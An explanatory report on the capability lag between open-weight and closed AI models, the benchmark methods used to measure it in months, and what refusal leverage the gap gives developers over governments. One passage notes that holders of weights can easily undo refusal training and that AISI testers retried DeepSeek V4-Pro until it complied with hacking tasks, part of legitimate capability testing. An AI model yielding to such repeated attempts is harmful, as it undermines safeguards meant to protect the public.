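# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones, and what leverage the gap leaves to AI developers

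## Why would a gap between open and closed models give AI developers power over a state?

The gap between open-weight and closed AI models is the difference in ability between the best models that anyone can download and the best models that only their developers can run. So far, the closed models have been ahead. Some AI companies refuse some kinds of government work. If the best model a government can download is much worse than the company's, the company is withholding something the government wants, which gives it some power over what the government does. People in AI policy call this power leverage. The company has little of it if the government can download an equally good model.

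### What a developer controls, and when it stops

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program converts the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The developer finds the weights by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly over an enormous quantity of text until the predictions are good. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the file containing them has the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights), according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article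 from the Washington think tank CNAS. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

With a closed model, that file never reaches the customer. Someone types into a chat window, or a company's software sends a request over the internet, and the text goes to servers that run the developer's copy of the model and send back an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access levels, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to models whose weights anyone can download. People usually call a model closed if it falls anywhere short of that last level.

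Every request to a closed model passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a customer at the start, log what customers ask, and run each request past a classifier (a smaller program that flags dangerous ones). It can also ban an account, change the model's behaviour overnight, or withdraw the model.

A developer can cut off access to its models very quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both for every customer. It did so because it had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses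 that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same moment. International access to Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic had also been monitoring Fable's use, according to the statement, by keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. Anyone with enough hardware can run it on machines they control, which is called self-hosting. Their requests don't go to the developer, so the developer can't log them or cut off users by banning their accounts. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that developers who publish weights cannot rescind access to them. Sites that host the files can take them down, but that doesn't delete copies people have already made.

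Training a model to refuse certain requests does not give its developer much control either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, says that users who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again until it complied. A licence can forbid military use, but a developer who cannot see how the model is used would struggle to enforce it, especially against a government.

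What the developer does keep is the next model. A downloaded file does not improve by itself, and nobody has to publish its successor.

A customer with enough bargaining power can also get a closed model installed inside its own sealed network. The US government worried about this arrangement. In a court filing quoted by The News International, it warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology" during a military operation if it felt its red lines were being crossed. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* repeats a slogan that open-model enthusiasts use for this worry: "not your weights, not your brain." According to Newsday, Anthropic replied to the government that it cannot manipulate Claude at all once the model is running in classified Pentagon networks. If that's right, a company can lose live control of a model without publishing it, and its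 real chance to refuse comes before delivery.

### Two yardsticks

To tell whether one model is weaker than another, researchers give both the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. One AISI benchmark has 70 short hacking problems, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require more than ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts per problem, and its score is its average success rate. Benchmarks are imperfect, partly because a model may have seen the questions during training, but they are still the main evidence on how far apart two models are.

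Training compute, unlike a benchmark score, measures what went into a model. It is the number of arithmetic operations the developer's chips performed during training, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A US export rule of January 2025, which the next administration rescinded before its main obligations took effect, set its threshold for closed models at 10^26 operations. A chip that does a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and a hundred thousand such chips at full speed would need twelve days. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier AI in 2026 and price it at three to five billion dollars.

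Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so a shortage of compute is one reason to expect open-weight developers to trail. More importantly for a government, the developer pays for the training, and anyone who downloads the weights only has to pay to run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for serving open-weight or licensed models to government and critical services costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many states that could never train such a model can afford that.

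### The leverage argument

With those pieces in place, the case that a refusing company still has some power goes like this:

1. A state wants AI for surveillance, policing or war.
2. Some of the developers with the best models refuse to supply it for those purposes.
3. The state can self-host an open-weight model instead, and no developer can stop it.
4. That model is weaker than the frontier, meaning the most capable models released to the public at the time.
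5. So the refusal still costs the state something, namely the difference between what it could have done with a frontier model and what it can do with the open-weight one.

States want access to capable AI models. Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the US military had used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Developers sometimes refuse certain uses. DW reported that Anthropic's chief executive ruled out mass domestic surveillance and said AI was not yet reliable enough for deadly weapons with no human in ultimate control. Self-hosting is also common. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models by the time of its dispute with Anthropic.

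Most of the disagreement is over premise 4. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open models already match commercial ones for most tasks, and that "a government that holds the weights commands the capability on its own terms." If that is true, developers have nothing left to withhold, and the conclusion fails. Grogan is surely right about control, for the reasons above, but on capability, "most tasks" may leave out those for which a state would want the best model. In cyber operations, at least, the best open-weight models were some months behind closed ones in AISI's tests. Woodward and Rogoyski sum up the opposite view fairly when they call a trailing capability that a state runs for itself "a floor, not parity".

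The argument is also incomplete, because premise 2 covers only some developers. If another company has an equally good model and is willing to sell it, the state can buy from that company instead of using open weights. This is more or less what happened in Washington, where the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. A refusal leaves a state with only open-weight models if every frontier developer refuses, or if something else, such as an export order, keeps all of their models out of reach. Otherwise the state can buy the next best model on sale, which may be almost as good as the refusing company's.

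Where the argument does go through, its force depends on two quantities.

One factor is the size of the gap. Researchers measure it either as a score gap, the difference in score between the best closed and best open-weight models on the same day, or as a lag, the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level a closed one has reached. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of four months as of May 2026.

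The other is the gap's duration, meaning how long open-weight models go on trailing closed ones. The lag is also measured in time, but an example shows the difference. Suppose that the lag is a steady four months, and that all the frontier developers refuse a state access to their models on 1 January, the day the best of them releases a new one. By 1 May the state can download an equivalent, having lost four months' use of that model. But by then the developer has a better model, which the state can't match until September, and the state stays four months behind for as long as this pattern continues. If open-weight developers draw level one day, the state loses nothing from then on by being refused. If they stop publishing, the state is stuck with the last model it downloaded, and its lag grows from four months to five, then six, then a year.

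### Who is exposed

How much power developers have over a state depends a lot on where they are based. The United States has several frontier developers at home, so when one refuses, it can go to another, and it has worked to keep that option. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2026) that relying on any one partner is "irresponsible", and that the Pentagon had signed up a range of suppliers, with open models as "a new effort." Open weights give Washington a fallback if all its suppliers refuse at once.

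China's position is different, because its own companies publish the leading open-weight models. USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If Beijing were refused American models, it would still have the best models its own industry can make, and it wouldn't have to wait for their public release. This early access may come to matter more. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a policy taking shape in which basic models are released freely, frontier models face a security review, and the most sensitive models stay inside the country. Foreigners might then be unable to download the best Chinese model.

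Woodward and Rogoyski call every state outside the United States and China dependent, "to varying degrees". The leverage argument applies to a narrower group, the states that have no frontier developer of their own that will serve them and therefore rely on open weights. Such a state needs a foreign company's permission to use frontier models, and it needs another foreign company, most likely a Chinese one, to keep publishing open models if it wants a decent fallback. The company doesn't always make the decision. In June 2026 Anthropic disagreed with the order but switched its models off anyway, so part of what looks like a developer's leverage over foreign states may belong to the developer's government. France's president drew that lesson publicly, warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

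Whether a dependent state has to make do with second-tier AI depends on how many months open models trail closed ones, whether public benchmarks show the full lag, and whether the lag is the same for hacking or long unsupervised jobs as for answering questions. A four-month lag might not matter to a police force sorting camera footage, but it could matter a great deal to a cyber command. A company's leverage also depends on whether the lag hurts enough that refusing to supply the state would change what the state does, and on how many years anyone will keep publishing open models good enough to keep the lag short.

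## How do researchers turn benchmark scores into a lag in months?

To measure the lag in months, researchers plot capability scores over time, with one line for the best closed model available at each date and another for the best open-weight model. Each line stays flat until someone releases a better model, then jumps. Because open-weight models trail, their line sits below the closed one and to its right.

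On a chart of the best open-weight and closed scores over time, the score gap is the vertical distance between the two lines on a given day. The lag is the horizontal distance, the number of days since the closed line reached the best open-weight model's score.

### Measuring both distances for one model

Epoch AI's table of September 2026 has the figures for an example. They are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that Epoch fits to results on many benchmarks. These are the latest steps in its closed line:

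| Closed model | Developer | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.3. The best closed model that day was Fable 5, at 162.5, so the score gap was 5.2 points. GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first closed model to pass 157.3, on 5 March, so the lag was 133 days, or 4.4 months.

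One day earlier, both numbers were far worse for open models. The best open-weight model on 15 July was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 152.0, so the score gap was 10.5 points. Closed models had passed 152.0 in November with Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag was 239 days, nearly eight months. The lag grows by one day every day between open releases, then drops suddenly when a good open model comes out. A lag measured on a single date therefore depends heavily on the date chosen, which is why the more careful studies average over months.

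### Why the same gap can mean fewer months

If the line for closed models rises steadily by *r* points a year, it takes *g*/*r* years to rise *g* points, so a gap of *g* points means a lag of about *g*/*r* years.

Epoch AI estimates that the line has climbed 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI launched the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for the older kind of model was 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, K3's 5.2-point gap equals about four and a half months, which matches the lag measured by release dates. At 6 points a year, it would have equaled more than ten months.

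The same lag in months also means a larger gap in points when progress is faster. A four-month lag equaled 2 points at the old pace and equals nearly 5 at the new one. A state that relies on open models may therefore be missing more than it used to, even if those models are still four months behind. How much more depends on when the speed-up is dated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had earlier dated it to April 2024 and estimated it at 90%, somewhat less than the jump from 6 to 14 points a year.

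### One scale from many benchmarks

Measuring the lag in months requires a score that stays useful for years, and no single benchmark provides one. Early models score close to zero on a hard test and later ones close to 100%, and at either end a good model and a much better one get nearly the same score.

Epoch AI gets round this by stitching 41 benchmarks together. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability, θ, to the score one should expect:

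expected score = σ(*a*(θ − *d*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

Here *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores about 50%, and *a* is how steeply scores rise around that point. The fit estimates the difficulties from models tested on more than one benchmark. If the same models do worse on benchmark B than on benchmark A, then B is harder, and researchers can place a model tested only on B on the same scale as one tested only on A. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

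Epoch's scale is arbitrary, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch refits all the scores together when new results come in, so a model's score can change. OpenAI's o3 had 144 in the table that accompanied the October 2025 study of the lag and 147 in the September 2026 table, so subtracting a score in one table from a score in another is unreliable.

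According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the index went with roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon when the index launched. Time horizon, which is measured by the independent testing group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling, K3, which is 5 points behind Fable 5, could manage tasks about half as long, and a model 8 points behind could manage tasks about a third as long. The rate may well have changed since, but it gives a better sense of what a refused customer lacks than the points alone do.

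### Epoch's day-by-day comparison

In May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to measure the average lag between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, it did the following:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far.
2. Look back along the line of record-holding models, and find the last date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
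3. Count the days since then.

It then averaged the daily counts, which smooths out the jumps seen in the K3 example, and got a lag of four months. The average score gap over the same days was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The word "significantly" in step 2 matters because an ECI score is an estimate from a limited set of benchmark results, and it would have come out slightly different with a slightly different set. Epoch estimates this variation with a standard statistical method called the bootstrap. It draws results at random from its full collection, putting each one back after drawing it, so some results turn up more than once and others not at all. Then it fits the whole index again to the resampled results, and repeats the process many times.

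Each refit gives every model a new score. Epoch compares the open-weight model with the older closed one within each refit, so the samples are "paired". If a draw includes an unusual benchmark three times and this raises both models' scores, the comparison between them hardly changes. Comparing the two models' scores from different refits would add unnecessary noise.

Epoch treats an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it comes out ahead of the closed model in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is generous to the open-weight model, which can lose 19 out of 20 comparisons and still count as level. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

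The four-month figure is the cautious one, measuring how far back one must go before the data can no longer rule out a tie between open and closed models. The six-month figure estimates when closed models were most likely about as good as the open ones, and it seems the better guide for a government deciding what it loses by being refused access to closed models. It also fits better with the 8-point score gap, which closed models would need nearly seven months to climb at 14 points a year.

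The generous rule also makes it easier for a model to count as caught up when less is known about it, because a wide range of plausible scores can overlap with those of more rivals. In Epoch AI's September table, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a central estimate of 143.8 but a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Qwen3-Max is closed, so it doesn't affect the lag, but an open-weight model with an interval like that could count as level with closed models released many months after the ones it really resembles.

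Epoch AI's earlier study, from October 2025, averaged the horizontal gap between the open and closed staircases across score levels instead of across days. It reported a lag of around three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The calculated figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and the average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. This study also counted a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, counted as level with GPT-4, at 126, about 14 months after GPT-4 came out.

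The two studies don't establish that the lag grew from three months to four, although Epoch AI describes the newer gap as slightly larger. Four months is well inside the earlier study's interval, and the two procedures don't average the same thing. In the October version, no horizontal line can be drawn at a score that no open-weight model has reached yet, so the lag leaves out the newest gaps. These still count towards the score gap, which may partly explain why a 7-point gap corresponded to a lag of only three and a half months. Epoch also noted that recent open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had too few benchmark results to get a score, so the gap on the final date probably looked wider than it was.

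Both studies can use only public information. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that closed developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased, so its estimate of the lag may be too low.

### Starting and stopping a clock

Threshold crossing is a simpler method that needs no index or curve-fitting. Researchers mark off a series of scores on one benchmark, say every 5 percentage points. The lag at each mark is the number of months from when a closed model first reaches it to when an open-weight model does.

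OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to reach certain scores on several benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to reach many of the same scores. The lag for those scores is the time between the two releases, which is 130 days, or 4.3 months.

The method is easy to check. Because it works on one benchmark at a time, analysts can use it to see whether the lag is longer on held-out benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on. An index that blends public and held-out results can't show this difference.

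A weakness of this method is that the lag can depend heavily on exactly where the marks are. In Epoch's September scores, OpenAI's o1 passed a mark of 139.5 on 17 December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed it 34 days later with a score of 139.7. If the mark is 140, R1 just misses it, and the lag grows to 162 days, ending with DeepSeek's improved version of R1 in May 2025. Averaging over many marks and benchmarks reduces this sensitivity, as long as the analyst doesn't count the same pair of models repeatedly when one release clears several marks at once.

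Gaps in testing can also make the measured lag too long. If a benchmark's operators never tested the first open-weight model that would have reached a given score, the lag is counted to a later model that they did test. Researchers have to exclude cases where an important model is missing, which takes judgement. The first model to reach a score has also often had a lucky run. Operators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky run, and the lag is counted from a date that is a bit too early.

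Researchers can avoid choosing marks by using the open-weight model's own score as the mark. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) defines the gap for each open-weight model as *D* − *T*, where *D* is its release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, so its gap was 3.4 months. But it was 9 points behind Fable 5, the best closed model on sale, which scored 60.

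### Item response theory

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, used item response theory, a method borrowed from exam design. When students sit different exams, some harder than others, examiners can still rank them by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question.

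In the version CAISI uses, model *i* has a capability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

with the same S-shaped function σ as before. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the task solves it half the time. As θ rises above δ the chance goes towards 100%, and as it falls below, towards zero.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranging it gives

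*p*/(1 − *p*) = e^(θ − δ)

When two AI models attempt the same task, dividing the first's odds of success by the second's cancels δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). So if this statistical model is right, a given difference in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. The score gap therefore means the same thing whichever task the customer has in mind.

CAISI fitted all these capabilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five subject areas (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within an area. Then it set the scale so that a difference of 200 points triples the odds. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the scale as 400 points for a tenfold change, which is almost the same, since tripling twice is a ninefold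 change.

On that scale OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. Take a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. Its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 14 to 1, which is a chance of 14/15, or about 93%. The same factor does different things to easy and hard tasks:

| Chance that V4 Pro solves the task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
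|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

For routine work that V4 Pro already gets right nine times in ten, switching to GPT-5.5 prevents most of the remaining failures, but the customer might not notice for a while. The difference is obvious on tasks near the limit of what V4 Pro can do.

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the errors are independent, the gap could be anywhere from about 420 to 500 points, and the 93% could be anywhere from 92% to 95%. The larger worry is that the method assumes a single number can describe a model. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling θ, so the formula will underrate its mathematics and overrate its hacking. The result also depends on giving each subject a fifth of the weight. A ministry that cares only about software would want different weights and might get a different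 gap.

To convert scores into a lag in months, CAISI plots them against release dates and looks for the older American model that scored about the same. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 was released the day before V4 Pro, so the American frontier had risen by roughly 460 points in those eight months.

Item response theory can also estimate the ability of a model that has been run on only some of the tests, though with less confidence. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimated K3's overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, which it gives as the reason K3's margin of error is wider than the other models'.

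### The same model on three scales

GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, has a score on all three scales, so it offers a check on how much the choice of scale matters. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was 3.4 months behind. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. On the ECI, the first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, which makes the lag 6.9 months. Epoch's more generous statistical rule would presumably shorten that.

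Each method ends by subtracting one date from another, so most of the disagreement must come from the benchmarks used and the weight given to each. One published lag can be twice another even if nobody made a mistake. Comparing lags over time is meaningful only if the same people measured them in the same way.

### Looking back and looking forward

The 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 can be read as either a backward-looking or a forward-looking lag. In January 2025, the backward-looking lag was 130 days because the best open-weight model had just matched a closed model of that age. The forward-looking lag for September 2024 was also 130 days, since that is how long open-weight models took to match o1-preview, but nobody could have known this until DeepSeek released R1.

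All the figures in this section are backward-looking. The forward-looking lag for today's frontier depends on models that don't exist yet or that nobody has published. On 13 August 2026, 65 days after Fable 5's release, no open-weight model in Epoch AI's table had reached its score, so its forward-looking lag was known only to be more than 65 days.

Averaging the forward-looking lag over only the recent closed models that open ones have already matched will give too short an estimate, because it leaves out the slow cases that have not yet been matched. Dating each lag by the open-weight model's release avoids this problem, since every gap a new model closes is counted on that day, however long the gap had been open.

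A smaller choice is whether to measure the lag to a model's announcement or to the release of its weights. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The announcement is the right date for comparing the skill of two developers. A government that intends to run the model on its own machines has to wait for the weights, so its lag could be up to eleven days longer.

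A state that has just lost access to the frontier would want to know the forward-looking lag, which can only be forecast. K3 scored 5.2 points below Fable 5. If open-weight scores rise 14 points a year, as closed scores have been doing, open-weight models would need four or five months to match Fable 5. If the lag is stable, this forecast should roughly agree with the backward-looking measurement, as it does here. The two would diverge if open-weight developers slowed down or stopped publishing.

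## How far behind have open-weight models been since 2023, and how did DeepSeek and Qwen change that?

Before 2025, open-weight models usually took seven to seventeen months to match a leading closed model. In 2026 they have usually taken two to eight months, depending on who measures it. Most of the drop came when DeepSeek released two models around the start of 2025, and other Chinese developers have kept the lag fairly short since then. The lag shrinks with each strong open-weight release and grows again until the next.

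### Three ways of timing the same releases

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counts back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

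The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* does much the same with another Artificial Analysis measure, the Intelligence Index, which combines scores on a set of hard recent tests. Models from 2023 all score near the bottom of the index, so their order means little. As of 17 June 2026, the tracker covered 324 open-weight models, of which only 23 had outscored every earlier open model.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that using a single scale is a mistake, because a benchmark stops separating good models from better ones once developers learn to do well on it. They split the history into an early scaling era, a reasoning era, and the current agentic era, in which models carry out long jobs with tools, such as writing and testing software. For each era they chose a few benchmarks that people cared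 about at the time and ran most of the tests themselves. They set the era's best result to 100, averaged each model's scores, and timed how long open models took to match a closed one.

These are the lags the sources state, in months, with the matched closed model in brackets. Where a source gives only a date or the names of the two models, the missing details come from release dates.

| Open-weight release | Raschka | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Cloutier and colleagues |
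|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 2.3 (GPT-4o) | – | 17 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | – | 9.8 (Claude 3 Opus) | 7.5 (GPT-4o) |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 (o1-preview) | – | fell short of o1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | – | – | 8.5 (o1-preview) |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | – | – | 4.8 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | – | 2.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | – |
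| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | – | 3.4 (GPT-5.4) | 6 (GPT-5.2) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.1 (GPT-5.5) | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2.1 (Claude Fable 5.1) | – | – |

### The Llama years

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Cloutier and colleagues call its largest version, with 70 billion parameters, the first open model to approach the frontier, but it was still well behind. It averaged 39.9 on their four benchmarks for the period (school-level maths problems, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions), while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7. OpenAI had also released the much stronger GPT-4 four months before Llama 2. These scores aren't enough to calculate an exact lag, but developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 Turbo since March, so Llama 2 was at least four and a half months behind and probably a lot more.

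The French company Mistral partly closed the gap with Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 86 and became the first open model tested to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 17 months after that model's release. The actual lag was probably shorter, because Cloutier and colleagues tested only a few models from each era and may have left out an open model that beat GPT-3.5 Turbo sooner.

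Raschka's figure for the same release is 71 days, which is probably too short. Counting back 71 days leads to GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the month Raschka's chart begins. If an older closed model had already reached that score, the chart couldn't show it, and the real lag would be longer.

By August 2024, ordinary users could barely tell the best open and closed models apart. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, measured the gap using Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. According to Business Standard, the best closed model's lead fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to 0.5 in August, the month after Llama 3.1 405B came out.

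Yet the widest lag on record on the Intelligence Index, 9.8 months, came only four months later, in December 2024. Both can be true because closed models were hardly improving in this period, so a small score gap meant a long lag. Cloutier and colleagues say OpenAI was mostly trying to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter.

### What DeepSeek did

That 9.8-month record came from DeepSeek V3. Cloutier and colleagues give V3 a score of 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, and treat that as a match. The tracker gives a longer lag because it counts from the first closed model to reach V3's level, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which did so in March 2024.

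V3 had caught up with a kind of model that was already going out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which did far better than GPT-4o on hard problems in maths and science. If open developers had taken as long to match it as they took to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, they would have done so in early 2026.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, less than a month after V3 and 130 days after o1-preview. It could move quickly because it built R1 from V3, which it had already trained. It trained V3 further by rewarding it for correct answers, so that it learned to write out long chains of working. DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the method. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and that the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker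 of AI chips, fell almost 20% a few days later. In February 2025, Mozilla's measure of the gap between open and closed models on Arena was close to zero.

How closely R1 matched o1 depends on the test. On Raschka's scale, it reached the level of o1-preview. On the harder benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the reasoning era, it was 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed that gap only in May 2025, with an improved version called R1-0528. By that measure, the lag was eight and a half months instead of four. Even so, open models began the reasoning era much closer than they had begun the previous one, when Llama 2 was 35.8 points behind.

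R1 looks weaker still in hindsight. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) compared models from a year earlier on its current tests, which put more weight on agentic work. The best open-weight model of April 2025 was an updated V3, with 22 points, so R1 can't have scored higher. The best closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 35. The tests that matter for today's uses thus show a wide gap in early 2025, when chatbot voters saw near parity.

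DeepSeek's main contribution was to show that when a closed developer released a new kind of model, an open version could follow in months, even if it was slightly worse. R1 also got people using Chinese models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody did any economically valuable work with R1. That seems too strong, since Understanding AI reports that Chinese companies rushed to put it in their products, but R1 was certainly better at exam questions than at jobs.

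After R1 the lag grew again. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick disappointed, while Google and OpenAI moved ahead with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's newest model, V3.1, in September 2025, the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. The US Commerce Secretary gave the result a political framing, as proof of American dominance, but it fits the general pattern of that year.

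### What Qwen did

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, released its Qwen3 models from April 2025 onwards. They never produced a single dramatic jump like R1. Their importance was that there was a good one at nearly every size. Understanding AI listed four of them with their scores on the Intelligence Index of the time, which used easier tests than the current one:

| Model | Parameters | Score |
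|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 4 billion | 43 |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | 32 billion | 52 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 80 billion | 54 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 57 |

The largest of these has nearly sixty times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only 14 points higher. A company that needs to do a simple task a million times can pick the smallest model that does it well enough and run it on cheap machines. Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed, so in 2025 Qwen did less than DeepSeek to reduce how far the best open models trailed closed ones.

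Qwen greatly increased the number of people relying on open weights. By March 2026 users had downloaded its models 942 million times from Hugging Face, against 476 million for Meta's Llama, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese account of Mozilla's report. Nathan Lambert, who helped build open models at the Allen Institute for AI and follows the field closely, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that scientists everywhere used to experiment on Llama and now use Qwen by default. If so, Qwen may shorten the lag indirectly, because discoveries made on its models can help everyone build their next ones.

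The small models have kept improving. In August 2026 Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026), one point below both GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and an August update of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. At one byte per parameter, Qwen 3.8 27B takes up 27 gigabytes, small enough for a single high-end graphics card. A government with little money for hardware may care more about that than about how close the largest open model gets to the frontier. The score calls for some caution, though, because Lambert mentions numerous complaints that an earlier flagship, Qwen 3.5, did better on benchmarks than in use.

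### From Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.2

In November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of a trillion-parameter model. Google released Gemini 3 Pro twelve days later, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within the month, which gave open developers a higher level to reach. Cloutier and colleagues date the agentic era from Opus 4.5, because it was reliable enough for people to hand it whole programming jobs.

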